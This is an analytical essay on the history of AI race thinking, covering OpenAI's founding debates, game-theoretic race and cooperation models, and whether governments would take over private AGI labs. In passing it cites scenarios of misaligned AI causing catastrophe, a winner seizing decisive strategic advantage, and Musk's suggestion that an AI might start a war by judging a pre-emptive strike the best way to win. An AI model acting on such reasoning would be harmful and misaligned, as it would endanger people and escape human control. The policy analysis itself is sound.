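This picture of the race supported three conclusions:

- The world is safer with fewer rival projects.
- Leaders who share a fear of misalignment can make deals with one another.
- Much depends on trust within a small circle of people.

The clearest argument for having fewer AI projects is *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. The post argues that while DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop and check its work if it seemed close to something dangerous, and that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it was alone. It adds that OpenAI could create more competitors, some of them less careful, by publishing its research.

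The post also describes how two well-meaning labs could end up rushing. The first skips some safety work because it fears that the second will release a dangerous system. The second sees the first hurrying and trusts itself more than its rival, so it releases an AI that it believes is safe but has not finished checking. Neither lab has to want money or power for this to happen. Competition also leads teams to give up safety in the 2013 model, where a team without rivals would have no reason to do so.

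OpenAI's founders had started from the opposite belief. In a March 2016 draft answer for a magazine, Brockman suggested that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Several commenters under the post defended OpenAI on similar grounds, as a safeguard against one company gaining an unbeatable lead. The two sides were worried about different dangers. The conclusion is sound for accidents, because a single project has less reason to rush. It is doubtful for tyranny, because nobody could resist whoever controlled that project.

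*Deals between leaders.* Some of what the founders wrote supports the second conclusion. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. This puts his enmity towards other labs below 1. In March 2019, OpenAI's draft announcement of its for-profit arm repeated an offer to avoid a competitive race by merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

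But an offer does not guarantee a deal, and the founders' emails about DeepMind are mostly about hiring researchers before it could. The 2017 negotiations are stronger evidence against this conclusion. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all written about the need to make AI safe, yet they could not agree on who should be in charge. People who fear the same disaster have a reason to avoid it together, but each may also believe that he should be the one in control. And if Musk's account of Page is right, one of the most powerful people at Google did not share that fear.

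Altman's plan for five governors relied on trust within a small circle, and so did some of OpenAI's funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. According to the post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the foundation did not think OpenAI was short of money but hoped that Karnofsky would be a good influence. The circle was small enough that the post's author had once shared a house with Christiano, who by then worked at OpenAI.

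Trust mattered, but the founders had little of it. In the September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Altman then told a colleague that he had lost a lot of trust in them. Years later, Sutskever and another senior researcher, Dario Amodei, were among the staff who compiled memos about Altman's conduct, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Both left to found their own AI companies, and Musk started a third, xAI, in 2023.

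Distrust of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust inside OpenAI helped lead to more labs. Researchers who lose faith in a lab's leader can raise money and start another lab, which is a serious problem if having fewer projects is safer. A race between states should be less likely to gain players this way, because officials who lose faith in a president cannot create another superpower. Mistrust inside a government can still cause plenty of other harm.

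### A commenter asks about secret government projects

One commenter on the 2017 post suggested that an arms race was less likely between DeepMind and OpenAI than between a highly secret organisation funded by the US government and a similar one funded by China's. If so, the commenter argued, closing OpenAI or merging it with DeepMind would do nothing to reduce the danger.

Another participant replied that it might, because having fewer plausible competitors would improve the chances of a negotiated settlement, or at least of a peaceful standoff in which everyone was too cautious to move. The participant argued that the situation would be more urgent if OpenAI's openness allowed many groups to build a rapidly self-improving AI in secret than if the United States and China were each other's only real threat and both knew it.

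This reply applies the first conclusion, which was about labs, to governments, and it is reasonable as far as the number of competitors goes. But a standoff works only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing, and the question was about secret programmes. Two hidden projects could be harder to restrain than several labs that publish their results and hire each other's staff.

The participants then discussed how outsiders would recognise a government race. One suggested watching for governments hiring the best AI researchers away from companies. Somebody objected that a government could more easily pay Google's researchers to do secret work at Google, and that China could do the same with Baidu, its leading search company. Another participant noted that much of Baidu's AI research took place in Silicon Valley, an unlikely location for a secret Chinese programme. Someone replied that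 this was only the research people knew about.

Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that such programmes existed. The point about Google and Baidu is still a good one, because a list of racing companies might already be a list of state projects. Another commenter imagined a race in which states or criminal groups deliberately built a dangerous superintelligence while researchers hurried to build defences. LessWrong's readers were thus familiar in 2017 with the idea that states could race, but the post they were discussing had left it out.

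### Governments as customers

OpenAI's leaders were meanwhile discussing a "countries plan", according to an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. As PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* retells it, Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed nearly the opposite, that OpenAI could profit from the rivalry between major governments, including Russia's and China's, possibly by getting them to bid against each other.

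Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later head of policy at Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because not funding it would become dangerous. In an invented example, two governments can each buy access to OpenAI's technology for 1 unit. If only one buys, it gains an advantage worth 3 units and the other loses 3. If both buy, the advantages cancel.

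In this game, a government whose rival stays out gets 2 by buying and 0 by staying out. If its rival buys, the government loses 1 by buying too and 3 by staying out. So both buy, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had, while OpenAI collects 2 from the arms race that Hedley wanted to prevent. An agreement between the governments to stay out would save them the money and leave OpenAI with nothing.

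According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Hedley understood Brockman's case for the plan to be that the same approach had worked for nuclear weapons, so it could work for AI. He was appalled that people who accepted that AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented would consider selling it to Vladimir Putin. A junior researcher remembered thinking during a meeting that the plan was insane. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the idea and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

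OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said that people had at most discussed, in general terms, frameworks that might encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker's version is hard to dismiss because it rests on documents from the time as well as former employees' memories, though some of those employees had left on bad terms or joined a competitor. Al-Sibai had earlier reported, in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had heard of such a plan from several people. His account is second-hand and adds little independent support. How seriously the executives took the idea remains in dispute, but OpenAI's statement confirms that they talked about rivalry between nations and what the company might do about it.

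In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Farrow and Marantz discussed their article with the law professor Kate Klonick and treated the plan as a matter of national security. An auction requires that governments keep bidding and that the seller remain free to choose among them. But OpenAI was in San Francisco, under American law. If the US government had believed that Russia was about to win, it could have banned the sale or taken over the company.

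## 2017 to 2020: researchers begin to treat governments as the racers

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in artificial intelligence "will become the ruler of the world". *AI power and British strategy*, from the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, quotes the line as a reason for Britain and its allies to get ahead. Writers seldom mention that Putin also said nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its AI with other countries, as it shared nuclear technology.

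Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI system might start the war itself, if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win. When someone objected that companies were far ahead of governments in AI, Musk answered that governments need not follow normal laws and would take the companies' AI at gunpoint if necessary. In July he had seen China mainly as a likely thief of OpenAI's work, but now he described states as the main contestants.

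Putin's remark is poor evidence of a race between states, because he announced no programme and a country could lead in AI without building AGI. But governments with stronger technology industries were making plans. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China began with Beijing's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

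### Talking, racing and winning

By November 2017 two Cambridge researchers had written a paper about this kind of talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, have both companies and states as players. They mention industry research groups competing for a small pool of talented people, and countries such as China announcing national goals. They separate three dangers that are easy to run together:

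- Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to see AI as a contest that one side must lose.
- Actual racing gives the competitors a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it makes conflict more likely.
- Winning is dangerous even if the winner's AI works perfectly, because the winner may have power over everyone else.

The 2013 race model covers only part of the danger of racing. It assumes that teams know whether they are in a race, and it leaves out everyone who belongs to no team. That would include most countries, which have no frontier AI project but might still have to live under the winner's rules.

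In *AGI*, the slides for a conference talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) distinguished present-day AI races from a possible later race to AGI. Many competitions were already under way in research, business and military applications, and their leaders kept changing. A race to AGI might not allow several winners, and the leader might be impossible to catch. He noted that such a race could begin once people merely believed AGI was close.

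*The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, also predicted many AI arms races among countries, and sometimes violent groups, instead of a single duel between the United States and China. It compares AI to the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate. No country won a race for the combustion engine. If AI is like that, a model with one finish line and one prize is wrong for states, even if it describes their rhetoric well. People who expect an intelligence explosion still have a reason to keep that model. Much of the later argument over a US–China race stems from this disagreement about the technology and has little to do with either government's intentions.

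### Labs and countries in one research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began drafting a research programme in July 2017, before Putin spoke. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) opens with a lab that believes a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as cyber operations, intelligence analysis, military strategy and persuasion. Dafoe asks what arrangements would keep "firms and countries" from racing dangerously, treating both as players from the start.

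Dafoe thinks which of them matters more depends on what AI is useful for. While its main benefit is economic, governments act as sponsors. They support national champions, try to keep talented researchers at home and shut out foreign competitors. He calls this AI nationalism, a term from an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth. Once AI brings a strategic military benefit, Dafoe expects international security concerns to outweigh economic ones, or at least to shape them heavily. A state might then try to control the research, end its publication and treat it as a matter of national security.

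He lists four sources of catastrophe. The first is misaligned AI, which he thinks is much more likely if labs and countries are racing. The second is totalitarian rule made durable by lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance. The third is war between great powers, perhaps because one attacks before a rival's AI can shift the balance of power. The fourth is a slow loss of what people value, as each competitor keeps giving up its real aims to stay competitive. Firms alone could produce the misaligned AI and the slow loss of value, but the tyranny and war he describes are much harder to imagine without governments.

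Dafoe also asks what difference it makes if the leading team is a state or has a state's close support. This question was beyond the scope of the 2013 model, and Dafoe does not answer it either. Formal models with states as the players did not appear until 2021. He does conclude that if a race is likely, and if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading.

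The second condition holds in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, but Dafoe was not sure that it held generally. He cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. Secrecy may also alarm competitors more when the racers are states, because a government that closes its country's research may seem to be preparing to dominate, while a lab that stops publishing may seem to be protecting its profits.

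In a companion paper first drafted in 2016, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write that "developers" might abandon caution as they compete to reach superintelligence first. These racers have no nationality. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move a person's views, whatever those views are, rather than recommending one ideal policy. For example, someone who cares a little about economic equality and someone who cares a lot might both have reason to care more.

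Bostrom and his co-authors leave out advice that nobody would want every country to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave countries A and B stronger reasons to harm each other, advising each country to act on its own reasons would mean advising everybody to attack everybody else. Much advice about winning a national race has the same problem, because it helps one country only if its rival does not follow it.

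Like Shulman and Armstrong in 2011, they allow that a winner might keep everybody else safe. They write that it might be better to let "some actor" gain a decisive strategic advantage and step in if the world was about to fail to coordinate. The kind of actor matters. A government or an international body could conceivably monitor the whole world for dangerous projects, but a company would need a government's permission to do so or would have to behave like a government itself. The danger of winning that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe is greatest here, since the proposal relies on the winner using its power only to keep the peace.

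### Two countries with one research community

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding accepted the United States and China as the main players but disputed that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Their essay *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), published in Foreign Affairs, reviewed *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They pointed out that the two countries' AI sectors depended on each other for researchers, investment and ideas, so a policy meant to hurt the Chinese sector could also hurt the American one.

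This criticism applies to the unit of analysis as much as to the policy. In a race model, a state has one capability and one set of interests. But in 2018 "China's AI" included researchers trained in America and labs in California, and "America's AI" included Chinese graduate students and a large Microsoft laboratory in Beijing. Such ties give a government more to lose by racing. A government that believes it is in a race can cut them, though, and each tie it cuts makes the model of a state as a single player a little more accurate.

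### What would make companies cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI, still treated companies rather than states as the players. Brundage had suggested in 2015 that customers might reward careful companies. The 2019 paper added liability law and regulation as incentives to be careful, but argued that competition could still lead companies to invest less in safety than would be best for society. It treated this as a collective action problem, in which people would do better by acting together but each has a reason not to.

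"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they are confident that others will cooperate (high trust), expect to gain a lot from mutual cooperation (shared upside), expect to lose little if they cooperate alone (low exposure), expect to gain little by exploiting others' cooperation (low advantage), and expect a bad result if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

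The stag hunt shows how the conditions work. Two companies each choose between careful development (the stag) and rushing (the hare). If both are careful, each gets 2. A company that is careful alone gets 0, and a company that rushes gets 1 whatever its rival does. Being careful therefore has a higher expected payoff than rushing if a company thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. The table changes one payoff at a time. The numbers are only illustrative.

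| Condition | Change to the payoffs | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 3 each instead of 2 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone: 0.5 instead of 1 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Both rush: 0.5 each instead of 1 | 33% |

High trust raises the company's confidence that others will cooperate, instead of lowering the confidence it needs to cooperate itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, no amount of confidence is enough, so reducing the advantage of cheating has to come before building trust.

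Askell and her co-authors suggested correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. None of the five conditions depends on the players being companies, so the list applies to governments as well. But the payoffs differ. A company that is careful alone may lose its market, while a government might fear losing its independence. If the payoff for being careful alone in the example falls from 0 to −4, a player needs to be 83 per cent confident that its rival will be careful too. Governments also have no authority above them to punish cheating, which is why Rendall and colleagues think a race to the bottom is harder to regulate between states than within one.

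### How talk of a race could start one

If American officials believe that China is racing, they may speed up their own programmes, restrict exports and keep research secret. Chinese officials who see this may conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, and do the same. Both governments then have evidence for a belief that was false when they first acted on it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh include this possibility in the danger they see in race rhetoric, and other critics soon attacked the arms-race label. The notes to CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people frame AI competition, list two articles from 2019 whose titles deny that AI is an arms race.

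The argument is still current. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the framing a self-fulfilling prophecy. She says leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act as if they are in one, and because nobody knows where the finish line is, they will never find a moment to slow down or help anyone else.

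The strength of this argument depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a player who expects the other to rush will rush too, so a false rumour can ruin cooperation that both sides wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side rushes regardless of what it believes about the other, so the rumour makes no difference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the more hopeful view. It accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation.

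According to Dafoe, American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Public alarm still changed policy, although officials had learned little new. Within months the government had reorganised its technology policy and founded ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. The case is suggestive, but the alarm was about a real satellite, so it does not show that words alone can start a race.

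Dafoe thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, was the nearest thing to a Sputnik moment in AI, mainly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places that esteem the game. A company built AlphaGo, so if it did push governments to compete, labs can set off a race between states even when no government is already racing.

American companies used the idea of a national race to argue against regulation and for more funding. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors were citing China when they asked for more. This timing fits the self-fulfilling account, but the requests might have grown anyway,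 since AI was improving quickly and militaries had their own reasons to want it.

The defence of studying states is that they would be involved in the race even if analysts left them out. Dafoe imagines a lab that is months from superhuman abilities in hacking and espionage, and no intelligence service would treat that as a private matter. An analyst who models only companies may recommend a pact between labs that collapses as soon as one government orders its lab to move faster.

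Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned to the question in an article titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Transformer quotes him calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article points out that China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. But published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI.

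## 2013 to 2023: whether governments would take over private AGI projects

A government with no AGI programme of its own can enter the race late by taking over a private lab. It could take ownership of the lab (nationalization), or leave the owners in place and control the work through contracts, rules or security powers ("soft" nationalization). Takeover became a prominent public proposal only in 2024. In the decade before, analysts mostly treated it as something that might happen to a successful lab, and disagreed about how likely it was.

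In December 2013, Brian Tomasik wrote in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that powerful militaries would have to be very naive to let AI research continue in private indefinitely. He expected the American military to confiscate the AI project from Google or Facebook at some point, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He thought the US government was generally slow and incompetent with computers, but he made an exception for the National Security Agency and DARPA. He also pointed to the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

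A later version of the essay quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that once governments got serious about superhuman AI they were "likely to out-resource any private company". That same year he was planning a private Manhattan Project for AI.

Tomasik's examples are good evidence that the US government can build difficult technology when it tries. They are weaker evidence that it would confiscate somebody else's, because in all three cases it paid for the work itself. He did allow for three ways in which a private project could escape:

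- AI might improve so suddenly that nobody in government realised what was coming.
- The developers might stay hidden for long enough, although better surveillance would make this harder.
- They might move to a country where nobody could take them over, although other countries might refuse to tolerate such a haven.

The need for specialised chips has since made it harder to hide a project. Moving abroad mainly changes which government can seize it. A sudden jump in capability is the most serious of the three, and it troubled other writers too.

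### How a government would know when to act

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book described how a government might come to take over a private AI project. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising projects, he wrote, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was close. If prestigious scientists began to think it might be, the agencies would probably start to watch the people working on it. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". If political leaders were also convinced of the danger, they might regulate or ban civilian work in sensitive areas.

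Carrigan quotes this passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and calls it politically naive. He particularly objects to the assumption that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security system. This criticism does not imply that government control is less likely, because close ties to a firm would make it easier for a government to take over, though they might also give it less need to.

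In Bostrom's sequence, the agencies wait for scientific opinion to change, but a lab could make its breakthrough before most scientists are persuaded. Bostrom also thought AI research needed only a personal computer, which would make a small project even harder to catch in time.

In Katja Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano argued that a dominant firm was more likely to lose many of its assets by force than to get away with taking the world's, partly because even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy investment in people and equipment. But he made an exception for abrupt change, in which AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90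 per cent. He thought this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

If the leaders of labs expect a takeover, this should affect how they race, but it is not obvious in which direction. Take the 2013 race model with five teams, enmity of 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 and no information about capabilities, where the disaster risk is 80 per cent. Now suppose every team sees an even chance that the government will seize the winner's AI, and considers this exactly as bad as a rival's success. Winning safely is then worth 0.75 on average instead of 1, while a rival's safe success is still worth 0.5. The gain from overtaking a rival has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25. At the new equilibrium each team's safety level is

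*s* = (0.5 × 0.75)/(5 × 0.25) = 0.3

instead of 0.2, and the risk of disaster falls to 70 per cent. Teams take more care because they have less to win.

Tomasik expected the opposite, that private developers would speed up too if governments took an AI arms race seriously, although governments might later ban private work altogether. A lab might hurry to finish before the government acts, but the 2013 model leaves this out because its teams cannot choose when to finish. The model's result also covers only the race between labs, and a government that seizes the leading project may keep racing against another government.

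### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Tomasik and Bostrom imagined a government seizing a project in one dramatic act. Leung (2019), in her Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, described how control might instead tighten over decades. She studied what she called "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security.

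Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. Only the state can change the law, and the other two have to live with the result. Their relations change as the technology passes through three phases:

1. *Emergence.* The state pays for most of the research, because private investors find it too uncertain.
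2. *Commercialisation.* Firms turn the research into products and take over most of the funding. The technology spreads abroad, military interest grows, and people begin to worry about misuse.
3. *Consolidation and contestation.* A few firms dominate the market. A sudden event, such as a notorious failure or misuse, typically frightens the public and gives the state the momentum to regulate heavily.

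Leung placed AI in the second phase from 2013 onwards. Over the model's three phases, the state falls behind firms in its ability to innovate, so it increasingly depends on them for the best technology. It also becomes more willing to use the law against them, especially to keep the technology away from adversaries. The model therefore predicts more state control as a technology matures, through legislation rather than ownership.

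For AI, Leung predicted that the US government would turn to export controls, that firms would split into those willing to work with the military and those unwilling, and that researchers would lose influence. She expected export controls on AI software to have limited effect, since earlier controls had failed to stop cryptography from spreading. The United States has since relied on export controls, as she predicted, although the best-known ones restrict chips rather than software.

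The model also casts some doubt on Altman's remark about resources. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the federal government's share of American research spending fell from 65 per cent in 1960 to 24 per cent in 2016. A government could still outspend any company, but by the time it chose to, the companies would employ most of the people it needed.

Leung tested her model on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in America, and found that it fitted much of what had happened. But she had also used those cases to refine the model, so the fit is not an independent test. She considered nuclear technology too, rating it high for economic value and security but low for generality, and did not include it among her three cases. Forecasts of takeover usually rely on the Manhattan Project as a precedent, so a model built without it was likely to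 predict regulation instead.

Leung acknowledged that a method based on common historical patterns cannot predict exceptional events, and that AI might be exceptional. Firms could become more powerful than any before them, or tension with China could lead the American government to marshal its companies much more effectively than the model predicts.

### What the law already allowed

Fischer and colleagues asked which existing laws the US government could use to influence AI for national security reasons. They described ten ways it could do this and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them.

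| Legal means | What the government can do | Expected use for AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pay for projects and set terms | In use, more likely |
| Foreign investment limits | Block foreign investment in American companies | In use, more likely |
| Export controls | Restrict sales of technology abroad | In use, more likely |
| Visa vetting | Refuse visas to foreign students and workers | In limited use, more plausible |
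| Wider visa routes | Admit more foreign experts | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Stop inventors disclosing what is in a patent application | Perhaps in isolated cases |
| Screening before publication | Invite researchers to submit papers for review | Unlikely without much greater security fears |
| Defense Production Act | Require companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely without much greater security fears |
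| Antitrust enforcement | Restrict powerful companies, or threaten to | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" rule | Classify a whole field of knowledge in advance | Very unlikely without much greater security fears |

The means at the top of the table mostly help American labs or keep their work from foreigners, while those that would give the government power over an unwilling lab are nearer the bottom. The "born secret" rule comes closest to treating AI like the atomic bomb. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists. Extending the rule to AI would require a similar law, which many legal experts would consider unconstitutional.

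None of the ten transfers ownership of a company, but a government could combine several to gain something close to control, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lab uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power to serve customers and 40 to train its next model. The president then decides that national defence requires using the lab's current model to search military software for flaws. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, Title I of the Defense Production Act allows the president to require that certain contracts or orders take priority over all others. If a priority order for this work needs 70 units, the lab has 30 left for its customers and its next model. The government then decides what most of the lab's computers do, although it owns no shares in the lab and the lab still holds the model's weights.

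The Defense Department then offers to pay part of the cost of building a military version. If the lab pays the whole cost, the government can use the technical data only internally. If they share the cost, the government generally acquires "government purpose rights" and can let another contractor use the data for government work. If the government pays the whole cost, its rights are unlimited. A lab that accepts the money is therefore no longer the only organisation able to do the work. Finally, if the lab applies for patents on its inventions, a secrecy order can prevent it from disclosing them.

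The lab could resist by turning down the development money, challenging the priority order in court, or threatening to move abroad. Its staff could also leave. The Defense Production Act provides for a reserve of industry experts who would serve in government during an emergency, but they have to apply to join, so a president could not use it to conscript AI researchers. The government could take control of a lab's computers much more easily than it could keep the lab's staff.

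In 2021, Fischer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply the Defense Production Act to AI, except perhaps to get priority for specially designed chips. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, however, argues that the act is an important security tool because it lets the government secure the hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing power that AI depends on, and decide who gets them first. In October 2023, President Biden used the act in an order requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. His successor revoked the order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

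Fischer and colleagues left out wartime and crisis powers, and new laws that Congress might pass in an emergency, though they noted that these could give the government much stronger control. Their catalogue therefore describes what the government could do in ordinary times. Tomasik and Bostrom were describing a government that suddenly believes a company is about to build the most powerful technology in history, and in that situation the omitted powers would matter most.

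### Projects with military ties

If armed forces had been preparing to take over AGI research, they might have started by funding it or placing their own people in it. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for such connections in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), the first worldwide survey of AGI projects. It identified 45 projects, most of them academic or corporate. Almost all, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or allied countries.

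In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely and found 72 active projects. They also calculated that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. They found military connections in nine of the 72, compared with ten in 2017, but their list of projects with such connections in 2017 has only nine names. The tenth is probably Cyc, a long-running American project, which is on the equivalent list for 2020 but not among the projects that gained military ties after 2017.

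The fall from ten to nine is too small to mean much. Most of the projects with military connections were academic and received basic research grants from agencies such as DARPA. Cyc had worked for defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis, and a company linked to another project, Soar, advertised mostly tactical military uses. Two Chinese government projects had worked with a military medical academy. One project active in 2017 belonged to Singapore's main defence research agency, but it seems to have stopped when its leader left.

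Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, on the public evidence, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private research. Their survey is reasonable evidence against large, open military programmes in 2020, but it cannot rule out secret ones. It used only published information and searched mainly in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not tell whether 61 of the 72 projects had military ties, and they found six that had been running in 2017 but were not publicly visible then.

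The counts are also weak evidence about whether governments would take over later. Tomasik expected armies to step in only once a company was close to building AGI, and no company was close in 2020. A survey that found private firms in charge is therefore as consistent with his forecast as with the view that governments would stay out.

### Magma, a company left in charge

Some of the most detailed scenarios of the period kept a private company in control throughout. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017, wrote about Magma, an imagined AI company whose name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky asks how it should use that time to reduce the risk of misalignment.

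Choosing a lab as the player suited his question, since its staff would have to do the technical work whoever was in charge. It also made the advice usable, because labs were more likely than presidents to read it. But in the scenario, a government has up to two years to notice Magma. During that time Magma would have to train and test its system and keep its plans from leaking. If Bostrom was right about intelligence agencies, or Tomasik about the military, someone else might take over the decisions before Magma finished its safety work.

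A plan written for Magma would then need to cover what happens to its safety measures after a takeover. New managers might keep the same researchers and precautions, or they might order the researchers to hurry because of a foreign rival. Karnofsky's scenario and Tomasik's forecast are both possible, and they differ mainly in how much the government knows and when it finds out.

### Why a government might remain a customer

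States have usually bought important technology and left its makers alone, which is evidence against the claim that takeover is inevitable. Making any tank or missile requires electricity, yet much of the electricity industry developed under private ownership. Armed forces also depend on steel, explosives and computers, and mostly buy them. A government can protect its military advantage by keeping only the last steps of production secret, because a rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber without the designs and the engineers.

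On this view, a general AI model is more like electricity than a bomb. A defence ministry would buy access to it and add classified data, special tools and people who understand the task. The ministry would need to guard those additions but not the whole industry that produced the model. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments have overseen so much of the work, from the materials to the finished product.

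The early dealings between the Pentagon and AI companies fit this pattern. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. News that Google was a contractor came out in March 2018, and more than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that it withdraw. About a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Leung reports that Anduril, a defence start-up, began to work on Maven, plausibly to fill the role intended for Google. The government could turn to another supplier without forcing any company to work for it.

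Whether the comparison with electricity holds depends on how much work remains after the model is trained. If making it militarily useful takes years of secret engineering, a government can safely leave the model in private hands. If the model can plan and carry out a cyberattack on request, most of its military value is already in the weights, and a foreign spy can steal that value by copying them. The objection therefore weakens as models become able to do more without special tools and expert help.

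Electricity also became available to every industrial country, so no government could keep it from a rival for long. The most capable AI requires expensive chips and very large data centres, which gives a leading country something worth protecting. But a government can protect it without taking ownership of the company, by requiring guards, security clearances and background checks, or by restricting exports.

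The objection is therefore strong against the idea that governments must nationalize AI labs, and much weaker against soft nationalization. It does not rule out Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a government-run American project, but anyone making that forecast has to explain why AI would follow the nuclear precedent when so many other technologies did not.

States can usually stay customers partly because suppliers compete. In 2018 the Pentagon could let Google withdraw because other companies were able and willing to analyse its drone footage. If one lab were far ahead of the others and refused to sell, the government would have to go without the technology or compel the lab to provide it.

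## 2021 onward: formal models with states as the players

If a government takes over its leading lab, it also enters the lab's race, and its rivals may then be other governments. International relations scholars began building formal models of that contest in 2021, when two teams presented papers to the American Political Science Association. The political scientist Robert Trager was on both teams.

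Both papers keep the 2013 race model's basic trade-off, in which a racer goes faster by taking fewer precautions. But they allow for possibilities it left out, such as a state waiting for safer technology or a weaker state winning by luck. These changes affect the 2013 model's conclusions that more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous and that a close race is the most dangerous kind.

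### A laggard that can wait

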